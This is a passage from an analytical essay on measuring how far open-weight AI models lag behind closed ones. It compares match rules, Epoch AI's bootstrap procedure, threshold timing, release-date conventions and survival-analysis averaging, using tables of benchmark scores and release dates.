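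The simplest solution is to set the margin on the capability scale. A one-point margin on the ECI would mean two percentage points on WeirdML at a score of 50%, and about 0.4 at 95%. This also makes it easier to judge whether a margin is reasonable. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, the research group METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. If that still holds, the longest tasks a follower can handle are about 24% shorter than the leader's when it is two points behind, and about 34% shorter when it is three points behind, which some users would notice.

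### Epoch AI's May 2026 procedure

For its estimate of May 2026, Epoch AI used a version of the significance rule based on a paired bootstrap. The calculation covers every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and works like this:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score on that day.
2. Draw a random sample from all the benchmark scores in the database, with replacement, so that some scores appear several times and others not at all. Fit the whole index again to this sample, which gives every model a new score. Repeat this many times.
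3. Take a closed model that once held the record. Count the share of refits in which the open model beats it, always comparing the two scores from the same refit.
4. If the open model wins in at least 5% of refits, treat it as having plausibly caught up with that closed model.
5. Find the most recent date on which the record holder was a model that the open one had caught up with. The number of days since then is the lag for that day.
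6. Average the lags over all the days.

The average lag is four months. Epoch AI also tried a stricter version, requiring the open model's main ECI estimate to be higher than the closed model's, and got six months.

The comparison within each refit matters most. Suppose three refits give the follower scores of 147, 150 and 156, and the leader scores of 149, 152 and 158. The two ranges mostly overlap, but the leader is ahead by two points in every refit. Most of the variation comes from the scale shifting up and down, which doesn't affect which model is better.

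Something like this happens in the real data. GPT-5 defines the 150 mark on the scale, yet its interval in the table runs from 146.4 to 157.6. That range can't be uncertainty about where GPT-5 stands. The refits probably stretch or shift the whole scale, moving the other strong models' scores together with GPT-5's.

Epoch AI has since replaced this way of fitting the index. It describes the current method as Bayesian, so the method directly produces a range of plausible scores for each model. An analyst could still make the same paired comparison by drawing many sets of plausible scores and counting how often the open model scores higher.

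### From four months to six

The two versions apply the same rule with different thresholds for the share of refits in which the open model has to win. The threshold is 5% for the four-month estimate. It is about 50% for the six-month estimate, because a model with a higher main estimate will win in about half of the refits. The 50% figure is approximate because the ECI intervals are lopsided, usually extending much further above the main estimate than below it.

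If the differences between refits follow a bell curve, each setting corresponds to a margin by which the open model can be behind and still count as a match. The margin is zero at 50%, 0.67 standard errors at 25%, one at 16%, and 1.645 at 5%. The data give no reason to prefer 5% over 10% or 20%. Statisticians use 5% by convention for a different purpose, which is to avoid announcing a difference that isn't there.

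Epoch AI's table can show how the average changes as the margin grows. The figures below come from applying the margin rule to the published scores for each day in the same period.

| Margin in ECI points | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | about 6.5 |
| 2 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 3.8 |
| 4 | about 3 |
| 6 | about 1.5 |

With no margin, the estimated lag is seven months, not the six that Epoch AI reports. The reason isn't clear, but Epoch AI may have used a slightly different set of models or scores.

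The average lag falls by more than two months when the margin rises from one point to two. Most of this drop is due to Kimi K2.5, which was the best open-weight model for roughly half of the period. It scored 148.22, 1.78 points below GPT-5 and 1.99 points below GPT-5 Pro. Once the margin covers both gaps, its lag is measured from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 instead of GPT-5 in August. Margins of 1.7 and 2 points reflect nearly the same judgment of what counts as a small difference, but they produce lags for Kimi K2.5 that differ by more than three months.

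Epoch AI's lag estimate of four months corresponds to a margin of between 2 and 3.5 points. Dividing that margin by 1.645 gives a standard error of about 1.2 to 2.1 points for the difference between two models. The table doesn't give the level of its intervals, but Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes intervals from the 5th to the 95th percentile for the specialised versions of the index. If the table also shows 90% intervals, the standard error of a single model's score is about 3.3 points. If the two models' errors were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, so pairing seems to remove more than half of the noise. Without pairing, the margin would be over seven points, and the same 5% setting would give an average lag of about a month.

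Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate also used the significance rule, counting an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2 therefore matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. Under the exact rule, the match would probably have come eleven weeks later, with Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1-405B as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, even though it scored two points lower. Under the significance rule, then, open-weight models were not behind at all from July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

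Epoch AI didn't state the significance level it used in October. The average lag rose from three months to four between the two estimates, but a small change in the match rule could produce a difference of that size. The two estimates also cover different periods and average over different things, so the increase is weak evidence that open-weight models have fallen further behind.

### One model under each rule

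Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's table, with a score of 151.60. It came out on 20 April 2026. The closed record had risen on six dates in the preceding seven months:

- GPT-5 Pro scored 150.21 on 7 October 2025.
- Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.45 on 18 November.
- GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.19 on 11 December. OpenAI released the standard GPT-5.2 on the same day, and it scored 153.72.
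- GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.89 on 5 February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, also from that day, scored 155.28.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.63 on 19 February.
- GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.73 on 5 March.

The lag runs from the release of the first closed model that Kimi K2.6 fails to match.

| Match rule | First closed model it fails to match | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days |
| Margin of 2 points | GPT-5.2 | 130 days |
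| Margin of 3 points | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 74 days |
| Margin of 5 points | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60 days |
| Overlapping intervals | None | 0 days |

Depending on the match rule, the same scores and release dates put Kimi K2.6 five months behind, two and a half months behind, or level. The interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The lower end of GPT-5.4 Pro's interval, 155.1, is well inside that range, and so is the lower end for GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 159.35.

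Epoch AI's own rule would probably give 74 or 130 days, since it works like a margin of 2 to 3.5 points. The exact number depends on the paired refits, which the table doesn't include.

Some of these results are much more fragile than others. Kimi K2.6 is 1.85 points behind Gemini 3 Pro and 2.12 behind GPT-5.2. Any margin smaller than 1.85 gives the same 153 days, and any margin from 2.59 up to 3.68 gives 74. But the 130-day result requires a margin between 1.85 and 2.59, a range of less than a point that a later refit of the index could easily eliminate.

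### Do noisier tests make the lag shorter?

The main objection to the significance rule is that a worse test makes a match more likely. The rule counts a follower as matching the leader when the test fails to show a significant difference, which can happen because the test is too small or too noisy. In the made-up case at the start of this section, a follower four points behind the leader passed 36% of the time with a standard error of two points and 74% of the time with a standard error of four, although the follower had not improved.

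The objection is correct, and the effect is large enough to matter on real benchmarks. In CAISI's results, the difference between GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 has a standard error of 2.5 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 6.0 points on PortBench, if the errors are independent. Under the significance rule, GLM-5.2 would count as a match if it were up to 4.1 points behind on the first benchmark and 9.9 points behind on the second. It was further behind than that on both, so it would not have matched on either. But a follower seven points behind on both benchmarks would count as a match on PortBench and not on SWE-Bench Verified, only because PortBench is less precise.

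The same thing would happen to Epoch AI's average. If the standard error of the difference rose from 1.5 points to 3, the margin would grow from about 2.5 points to 4.9, and the average lag would fall from four months to about three. A developer that wanted its follower model to show a short lag would therefore have a reason to publish few scores. Epoch AI limits this by requiring at least four benchmark results for each model, but a model with four results will still have a noisier score than one with twenty.

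The exact rule can also bias the estimated lag. A record is the highest of many scores, and the highest score usually belongs to a model that was lucky as well as good. Suppose a leading group has five equally strong models and a following group has two that are just as strong. On average, the highest score among the five will be about 1.16 standard errors too high, and the highest among the two about 0.56. The leading group will appear about 0.6 standard errors ahead through luck alone, and noisier tests will widen the gap. Closed developers often have more models on a benchmark than open ones, so noise can make the lag look longer under the exact rule.

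Another argument for a lenient rule is that a missed match can add months to the estimated lag. Under the exact rule, a follower that is truly level fails half the time, and its developer may need months to release another model. A lenient rule also suits some users of these estimates, such as people who have to repair software before attackers get a new capability. They need to know the earliest date an open-weight model could plausibly have it, so assuming a match too early is safer than assuming it too late. Epoch AI's wording fits this purpose, since it treats the open model as having "plausibly caught up".

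The four-month figure is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the scores, and none of this supports quoting it as the best estimate. For a central estimate, the 50% setting is more natural, and Epoch AI's stricter figure of six months should come first.

### A margin fixed in advance

Medical researchers have a standard solution to the same problem, called a non-inferiority trial. To test whether a cheaper drug works as well as the usual one, they decide before collecting data how much worse it could be without the difference mattering. The cheaper drug passes only if the trial rules out a larger shortfall than that. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a small, careless trial would fail to find one between almost any two drugs.

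For AI models, the rule would be

(L − F) + 1.645 × SE ≤ m.

Under the significance rule, the analyst assumes that the models are level until the test shows otherwise. Under the non-inferiority rule, the analyst assumes that the follower is behind until it scores well enough on a precise enough test to show that it isn't, so a larger standard error makes a match harder to establish. The table applies both rules to Kimi K2.6, with a non-inferiority margin of three points.

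| Standard error of the difference | Lag under the significance rule | Lag under the non-inferiority rule |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 153 days | 74 days |
| 1.5 points | 130 days | 153 days |
| 3 points | 60 days | 256 days |

More noise shortens the lag under the significance rule and lengthens it under the non-inferiority rule. With a standard error of three points, Kimi K2.6 doesn't count as having matched GPT-5 under the non-inferiority rule, although it scored 1.6 points higher. This gives the follower's developer a reason to support more testing, though it seems harsh. Publishing the results from both rules would also be informative, because a large gap between them, as in the last row, shows that the scores are too noisy to determine the lag.

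Choosing m is difficult because an ECI point has no practical meaning comparable to the extra deaths or relapses that drug researchers can use to set a margin. The rough conversion to task length helps a little. Someone who thinks a model has to handle tasks at least three quarters as long as the leader's would choose a margin of about two points. Other choices are fine as long as analysts announce them before seeing the scores. An analyst who chose afterwards could pick the margin that gives the lag they prefer. Under the simple margin rule, Kimi K2.6's lag is 130 days with a two-point margin and 74 days with a three-point margin.

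### Timing both sides at fixed scores

Another approach avoids comparing pairs of models. The analyst picks a score t on a benchmark, starts the clock when the first closed model reaches it, and stops the clock when the first open one does:

lag(t) = (first date with F ≥ t) − (first date with L ≥ t).

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 study on the forum LessWrong, measured lags this way on 17 benchmarks, with thresholds at every 5% on most of them, and obtained about 110 usable lags. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first model to cross several thresholds. DeepSeek R1 crossed some of them on 20 January 2025, so each of those thresholds gives a lag of 4.3 months.

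This rule is exact at each threshold, but the spacing between thresholds adds a margin that depends on where the scores happen to fall. If the leader scores 54% and the follower 50%, both have crossed the 50% line, so the follower counts as having matched the leader. If the leader scores 50% and the follower 49%, the follower has missed that line even though it is much closer. The steps between thresholds also get bigger in ECI points near the top of the scale. With WeirdML's slope, going from 45% to 50% takes 2.5 ECI points, and going from 90% to 95% takes more than nine.

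The lag of a single model can depend heavily on the threshold. In the comments on the study, a reader asked what would happen if DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, officially scored 40% or 52% on ARC-AGI-2, a test made of abstract visual puzzles. It would cross several thresholds at once. The reader calculated a lag of five months at the thresholds that Gemini 3 Pro and other models had reached in November 2025, and eight to nine months at lower thresholds that Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro had reached first. One of the researchers agreed that this sounded right, though by release date the lag is about nine and a half months behind Grok 4 and six and a half behind GPT-5 Pro. The long lags would be real in the sense that no open model had crossed those thresholds before, but DeepSeek V4 Pro would be no worse than the closed models from November.

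The researchers also made many decisions about which lags to keep. No benchmark tests every model, so the first open model to reach a threshold on a leaderboard may not be the first that could have done so. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 reject thresholds where a missing model would probably have changed the result. They then overrode some of its decisions, in each case restoring a rejected threshold. When the same two models were first at several thresholds of one benchmark, they counted the pair only once. These choices seem sensible, and the researchers published their reasons, but another team would probably have kept a different set of lags.

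Comparable scores were also hard to find. The same reader asked whether the study could use CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 results, which include 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI had also measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 63%, while the model's official score was about 69%. The researchers were reluctant to mix the two sources because the test conditions differed. The difference of about six points is larger than the usual distance between thresholds, so an open model tested by CAISI could miss a threshold that it would have crossed in the official test. On another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, all the first crossings by open models rely on self-reported scores that the researchers added by hand.

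The choice of benchmarks mattered even more than the thresholds. Open models were about four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not openly available. The researchers suspect that developers of open models train more heavily towards public tests, and Epoch AI gives the same reason for thinking its own four-month figure may be too low. Part of the difference could have other causes. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a faulty setup there would lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the FrontierMath problems, which could have helped its models reach some thresholds early.

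Fixed thresholds make the most sense when they mark the point where a model becomes good enough for a particular job. Going from 49% to 50% on a set of puzzles doesn't mark such a point. Another comment on the study gives the example of experienced developers who want to understand the code they ship. They have to supervise the model closely anyway, so an open model at the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5 might be enough for them, even while the best closed models keep improving.

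## Which dates to subtract when scores rise in steps

Two analysts who agree on the scores and the match rule can still get different lags if they subtract different dates. By Raschka's calculation of 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither Kimi nor the closed model it had matched had changed.

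The scores come from the Progress Index, which the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October. The company's *AI Trends* describes the index as an item response theory estimate, like the ECI, that shows each model at its best-scoring level of reasoning effort.

Raschka uses the exact match rule, which measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as an open-weight model to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first closed model to score at least that high was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on about 1 September, 64 days before Kimi's weights became public.

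### Why the lag grows between releases

Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown by another 29 days. The lag on a given day is D − T, as in the earlier formula, but D is now that day instead of the follower's release date. T, the date on which the leader first reached the follower's score, stays fixed until the follower improves its record, so the lag grows by one day each day. When a better model takes the follower past another of the leader's records, T moves to a later date and the lag drops. A plot of the lag over time therefore has a sawtooth shape.

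The scores in Epoch AI's May 2026 table show a sawtooth pattern that repeats several times. The figures below come from applying the exact rule to each day of the period Epoch AI studied.

| Period in 2026 | Best open-weight model | First closed model ahead of it | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 | o3 | 260 rising to 285 |
| 27 January to 19 April | Kimi K2.5, then GLM-5.1 | GPT-5 | 173 rising to 255 |
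| 20 April to 28 May | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 rising to 191 |

The measured lag of open-weight models was more than eight months on 19 April and five months a day later. A new open-weight record doesn't always reduce the lag. GLM-5.1 raised the record from 148.22 to 149.94 on 7 April, but the lag kept growing because GPT-5 was still 0.06 points ahead.

The estimated lag can vary more over longer periods. In a comparison of Chinese and American models since 2023, Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. A lag quoted for a single day could fall anywhere in that range.

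The leader's newest releases have no effect on the lag as of today. *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the ECI by 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). It scored 368 on the Progress Index, 31 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Kimi's lag on 3 December would still have been 93 days if Fable 5.2 had scored 400 or had never come out.

The lag as of today can be read as the age of the oldest record set by a closed model that the follower hasn't matched. If Fable 5.1 scored slightly more than 337, its record had gone unmatched for 93 days by 3 December, and the lag was still growing. If the two models tied exactly, Kimi matched Fable 5.1 after 64 days, and the oldest unmatched record is a later one.

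### Which of the leader's models to count from

Raschka counts the lag from the first closed model that was at least as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro. It would be just as reasonable to count from the newest record-setting closed model that Kimi has beaten, which is probably Claude Fable 5.

Fable 5's release date and approximate score follow from another of Raschka's results. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, a level Fable 5 had reached 175 days before Ergo's weights came out on 1 December. Fable 5 was therefore released on 9 June and scored at least 323. Its score must be below 337, because otherwise Raschka would have counted Kimi's lag from June too. The time from 9 June to 4 November is 148 days.

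So Kimi was 64 days behind by one count and 148 by the other, with the same scores and match rule. The 84-day difference is the time between Anthropic's two releases. If each release shows roughly what the leader could do at the time, the leader passed Kimi's level sometime in those 84 days, but the scores don't show when. The lag is then between 64 and 148 days, and Raschka's figure is the low end because it is based on the leader reaching that level only on the day it released Fable 5.1.

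The high end is less certain, because another closed model may have set a record between June and September. GPT-5.6 Sol was out by late July, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the launch post for an earlier model, names it alongside Fable 5 as the strongest closed models. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, a different composite. Fable 5 scored 60 on that index in June, according to yaroslavvb's data. If GPT-5.6 Sol was also slightly ahead of Fable 5 on the Progress Index, but below 337, the high end would fall to between 100 and 148 days. Claude Opus 5, which was out by early September, could lower it further.

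The same 84 days between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 also explain the gap in Raschka's comparison of China and the United States. On 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177, so the best Chinese and American open-weight models were about three months apart. If Ergo had scored slightly more than Fable 5, its lag would probably have been 93 days too, even if it were still several points behind Kimi.

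A small change in score can also change whether the date that Raschka counts from is the low or high end of the range. When Kimi K3.1 Pro first became available in October, it had 55 points on the Intelligence Index, two more than Fable 5.1 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On those scores, Kimi had beaten Fable 5.1, so 1 September becomes the high end of the range instead of the low end. Four days later, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a new version, and Kimi went from three points behind the best closed model to 12 points behind.

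Other organisations choose their starting dates differently:

- Epoch AI's May 2026 procedure counts from the newest beaten model's last day as record holder, not from its release date, so the result is within a day of Raschka's method.
- AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, counts from the closed model that the follower most resembles. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6 from February on narrow cyber tasks and like Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on longer exercises, which gives a lag of four to seven months.
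- CAISI makes the same kind of comparison. According to NIST, it found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

A model that resembles the follower can be slightly better or slightly worse, so this method can give a lag at either end of the range. This makes little difference when the leader releases a better model every few weeks, but it could change the estimated lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro by almost three months.

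### Which day counts as the release

A developer may announce a model, let selected customers preview it, sell access through an API and publish the weights, all on different days. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached Moonshot's API on 23 October, with a promise to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that the weights were out. Customers could use the model 12 days before anyone could download it.

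The delay is sometimes deliberate. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the choice of dates on both sides gives six possible lags.

| Date for Kimi K3.1 Pro | Counted from Claude Fable 5.1 | Counted from Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming interface, 23 October | 52 days | 136 days |
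| Downloadable weights, 4 November | 64 days | 148 days |
| As of 3 December | 93 days | 177 days |

Dates on the leader's side can differ by much more. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't offer it through its API until 16 April 2025, and Epoch AI's table lists both dates. The first open-weight model with a higher score in that table appears to be Kimi K2.5, from 27 January 2026. Open-weight models therefore took 403 days to overtake o3 counting from the announcement, but 286 days, almost four months less, counting from the API release. The model OpenAI sold may also not have been identical to the one it announced.

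Tables of release dates can also be misleading when a developer updates a model without renaming it. Epoch AI lists the November 2024 version of GPT-4o with a score of 129.36 and a publication date of 13 May 2024, when the original GPT-4o came out. The same row gives the correct date, 20 November, in a separate column. An analyst who used the publication date would credit OpenAI with that score more than six months too early.

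### Models that the public can't use

Raschka counts only publicly available closed models and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Claude Mythos Preview may be one such case. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced it about five months before 29 September and gave access only to trusted cyber defenders. If it would have scored 337 or more on the Progress Index, Anthropic had reached Kimi's level more than six months before Kimi's weights came out. So even 148 days isn't a firm upper limit on Moonshot's lag.

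Ordinary releases involve some private time as well. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) mentions that Artificial Analysis helped Anthropic evaluate Fable 5.1 before its release. But followers also have finished models that they haven't released yet. If the leader had its model for a days before release and the follower had its own for b days, then

lag in development = lag between releases + a − b.

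Suppose Anthropic had Fable 5.1 for 60 days before releasing it, and Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro for 20 days before publishing the weights. The weights came out 64 days after Fable 5.1, so Moonshot would have been 64 + 60 − 20 = 104 days behind in development. These holding times are invented, since developers rarely publish real ones, but Moonshot's real holding time must be at least 12 days because Kimi was already on sale 12 days before the weights came out.

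If both sides wait equally long before releasing their models, the lag between release dates is correct. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too short because leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models. An estimate that is too short seems more likely than one that is too long, since a developer with a clear lead has less need to release quickly.

### Averaging over days or over score levels

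Averaging the lag avoids picking a single day, but there is more than one way to average. Epoch AI averages over calendar days, while *How far behind are open models?* uses one lag for each score level.

The two averages can be far apart. In a made-up case, the leader and follower start with equal scores, and the leader then improves twice. The follower matches the first improvement after 30 days, on the same day that the leader makes the second. It matches the second 300 days later.

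| Size of first improvement (matched in 30 days) | Size of second improvement (matched in 300 days) | Average over days | Average over score levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 2 points | 138 days | 55 days |
| 2 points | 20 points | 138 days | 275 days |

The lag climbs from zero to 30 days and then from zero to 300, so its average over days is (30 × 15 + 300 × 150) / 330 = 138. The size of the improvements doesn't affect this average. The average over levels gives every point the same weight, so in the top row it is (20 × 30 + 2 × 300) / 22 = 55.

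Each method has a weakness. The average over days gives the most weight to long waits, even if the follower was only a point or two short the whole time. The average over levels depends on the scale, so it changes if someone stretches part of the index. The LessWrong study's rule of counting each pair of models once per benchmark reduces this problem.

The lag averaged over days can also be longer than the lag at any recent release. Under the exact rule, Epoch AI's scores gave an average of seven months (213 days), but Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6 were 173 and 153 days behind when they came out.

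Anyone who plots lags over time also has to choose a date for each one. *How far behind are open models?* assigns the 4.3-month lag between o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 to January 2025, when the gap closed. Assigning it to September 2024, when the gap opened, would suit the question of how long the leader's lead lasted, but dating lags this way would make the most recent ones look too short. For scores that closed models first reached in September 2026, for example, the lag is known by early December only if open models matched the score within about three months.

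### Choosing dates to fit the question

Someone who wants to know how old the best downloadable technology is should use the lag as of today, counted from the release of the first closed model at least as good as the follower. For open-weight models, that lag was 93 days on 3 December 2026. The follower's release date should be the day its weights came out, because a model available only through its developer can still be switched off.

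The lag at release is better for judging how far one developer was behind another, because the passage of time after a release doesn't show that the follower has slowed down. It makes sense to calculate this lag from the dates when customers first got access to each model. For Moonshot, this gives a lag of 52 to 136 days, though private models could make the true figure longer.

The most useful evidence for predicting when an open-weight model will match a new closed one is how long earlier closed models stayed ahead. Fable 5 stayed ahead for 148 days, if no other open-weight model beat it before Kimi K3.1 Pro did. Fable 5.1 may still have been ahead after 93 days. Adding Raschka's 64 days to Fable 5.2's release date would therefore probably give too early a date for a match.

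An average over days is useful to people who need to know how far behind open-weight models are on a typical day, such as officials estimating how long a safeguard on closed models will be useful. The average over levels is more relevant to how long only the leader has each gain in capability.

Comparisons over time should use the same convention throughout, whichever it is. Raschka found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release. The matching figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the 64 days at release, which is a month shorter. Using the 93 days on 3 December instead would make it look as if Moonshot had made up almost no ground.

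## What few releases do to the estimate

Most new models have no effect on a measured lag. yaroslavvb tracked 324 open-weight models up to June 2026, and only 23 beat every earlier open-weight model. All the lags on the tracker's chart come from those 23 releases and range from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3. An estimate that depends on so few releases can be wrong even when the scores are accurate, and errors in the scores matter more because the next release may be months away.

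### Waiting for the next release

Outsiders can only see a follower's progress when it releases a model. Suppose that its models in development improve steadily, and that it releases one every R months. If it draws level with the leader at a random moment between two releases, the match becomes visible anywhere from zero to R months later, and R/2 months later on average:

average measured lag = g + R/2,

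where g is the time the follower took to reach the leader's level in development. A developer that was two months behind but released a model only every six months would appear to be five months behind on average.

Real releases are unevenly spaced, which makes the average wait longer than half the average interval. A random moment is more likely to fall in a long interval than a short one. With intervals R₁, R₂ and so on, the average wait is

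W = (R₁² + R₂² + …) / (2 × (R₁ + R₂ + …)).

In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, seven open-weight models set records from January 2025 to April 2026, at intervals of 128, 58, 129, 57, 70 and 13 days. Half the average interval is 38 days, but the formula gives 49 days.

A group of followers has a shorter wait for its next release than a single company does. If k equally capable developers each release a model every R months, at unrelated times, the average wait for the next release by any of them is R/(k + 1). With a six-month cycle, the average wait is three months for one developer and six weeks for a group of three. The seven open-weight records came from four developers: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Any one of them would probably have a longer measured lag than the group, even if it were just as capable.

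The leader's release schedule can cause the opposite error. The leader probably reached the follower's score in development some time before it released a model that good, which makes the measured lag too short. An average over days, like Epoch AI's, contains both errors:

average lag over days = g + W(follower) − W(leader).

Twelve closed models set records in the same table between December 2024 and April 2026, and their average wait was 29 days. The daily average would therefore overestimate the development lag by about 20 days. If both sides had set records equally often, the errors would have cancelled out.

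This calculation assumes steady progress and release dates unrelated to the leader's scores. But a developer may rush to release a model because it has just passed a rival, which shortens the wait. Counting the wait is also an error only if the estimate is about development. An estimate of when a capability became available to download should include it.

### Levels that the follower has not matched

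At any time, the follower has usually not matched some of the leader's recent scores, so nobody knows how long those lags will last. Leaving these scores out makes the average lag too short, because the scores that are hardest to match stay unmatched longest.

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate averaged the lag between the closed and open-weight frontiers over the range of scores that both had reached. The best open-weight model with a score was DeepSeek R1's May 2025 version, at 139.63, and the best closed model was GPT-5, at 150. Most of the ten points between them could not contribute to the average. OpenAI's o3 scored in that range and had been available for more than six months by the end of October, longer than the average lag of 3.5 months.

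Some levels look unmatched only because nobody has tested the right model. Epoch AI said at the time that it had too few results to score several strong open-weight models, so the current gap probably looked larger than it was. The May 2026 table supports this, giving Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, from July 2025, a score of 145.81, which is higher than o1 and less than two points below o3. With a two-point margin, open-weight models matched o3 after 100 days, instead of 286 under the exact rule.

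Survival analysis is a better way to handle unmatched levels. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, because they know only the minimum survival time for those patients. In a made-up example, a leader set six records in a year, and a follower released models on 1 April and 1 September. The table shows the situation at the end of December.

| Leader's record | Release date | Date matched | Wait |
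|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 January | 1 April | 3 months |
| B | 1 February | 1 April | 2 months |
| C | 1 April | 1 September | 5 months |
| D | 1 June | Not yet | At least 7 months |
| E | 1 September | Not yet | At least 4 months |
| F | 1 December | Not yet | At least 1 month |

The average wait for the three matched records is 3.3 months. Counting the other three as if their waits had ended raises the average to 3.7 months, which is still too short.

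The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method in survival analysis, uses each unmatched record for as long as it has been observed. At each waiting time when a match occurred, it counts the n records that were still unmatched and under observation just before then. If d of them were matched at that time, it multiplies the estimated share still unmatched by 1 − d/n.

| Wait | Records that lasted this long | Matched at this point | Share still unmatched |
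|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 3 months | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 5 months | 2 | 1 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |

Record F drops out of the count after one month and record E after four. The share still waiting falls below half at five months, so the estimated median wait is five months. The estimator can't give a full average, because record D's wait may last much longer than seven months.

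The next table uses the same method on real data, applying the exact rule to the twelve closed records in Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, up to 28 May.

| Closed record | Release date | First open-weight model to match it | Wait in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-A22B (July 2025) | 220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B (July 2025) | 122 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 286 |
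| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 256 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 195 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | None yet | At least 191 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | None yet | At least 168 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | None yet | At least 112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | None yet | At least 98 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None yet | At least 84 |
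| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | None yet | At least 35 |

The six matched records lasted 218 days on average. The Kaplan–Meier average, which also accounts for the six unmatched records, is 223 days, so the correction makes little difference here. Four of the unmatched records were younger than 122 days, the shortest completed wait, so they provide almost no information about how long a lead lasts. But treating all six unfinished waits as complete would wrongly cut the average to 167 days.

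The estimator assumes that new records will last about as long as older ones did. If open-weight developers have recently slowed down, even 223 days is too short. The estimator also treats the twelve waits as independent, but just three open-weight releases ended all six completed waits.

*How far behind are open models?* marks unmatched thresholds on its charts as "open pending" and leaves them out of its trend lines. Leaving them out doesn't bias comparisons over time, because the study dates each lag by when the gap closed. But the method can't show how long today's unmatched leads will last.

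In Epoch AI's May 2026 procedure, the lag on each day keeps growing until a new release reduces it, so the procedure doesn't drop unmatched levels as the October one did. This difference alone would tend to make the May average longer than the October one.

### How many observations there really are

Epoch AI's May 2026 average covers 148 days, but the follower's position changed only a few times in that period. Three open-weight models set records: Kimi K2.5 on 27 January, GLM-5.1 on 7 April and Kimi K2.6 on 20 April.

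Under the exact rule, five dates determine the average lag once the period is fixed. Three are the release dates of o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the closed models that the lag was counted from. The other two are the days on which Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6 changed which of these models it was counted from.

| Open-weight model removed | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8.1 |
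| GLM-5.1 | 7.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.9 |

If Moonshot had released either Kimi model after May, the average would have been about a month longer. GLM-5.1 makes no difference because it fell just short of GPT-5. The average is equally sensitive to closed releases. Without GPT-5, the average would have been 5.9 months, because the lag for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 would have started with GPT-5 Pro, which came out two months later.

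The formula for tasks that share a source also applies to days that share a starting point. The starting point divides the 148 days into stretches of 26, 83 and 39 days, and within each stretch one day's lag determines all the others. That leaves three observations at most. Since one stretch covers more than half of the period, the effective number is even lower:

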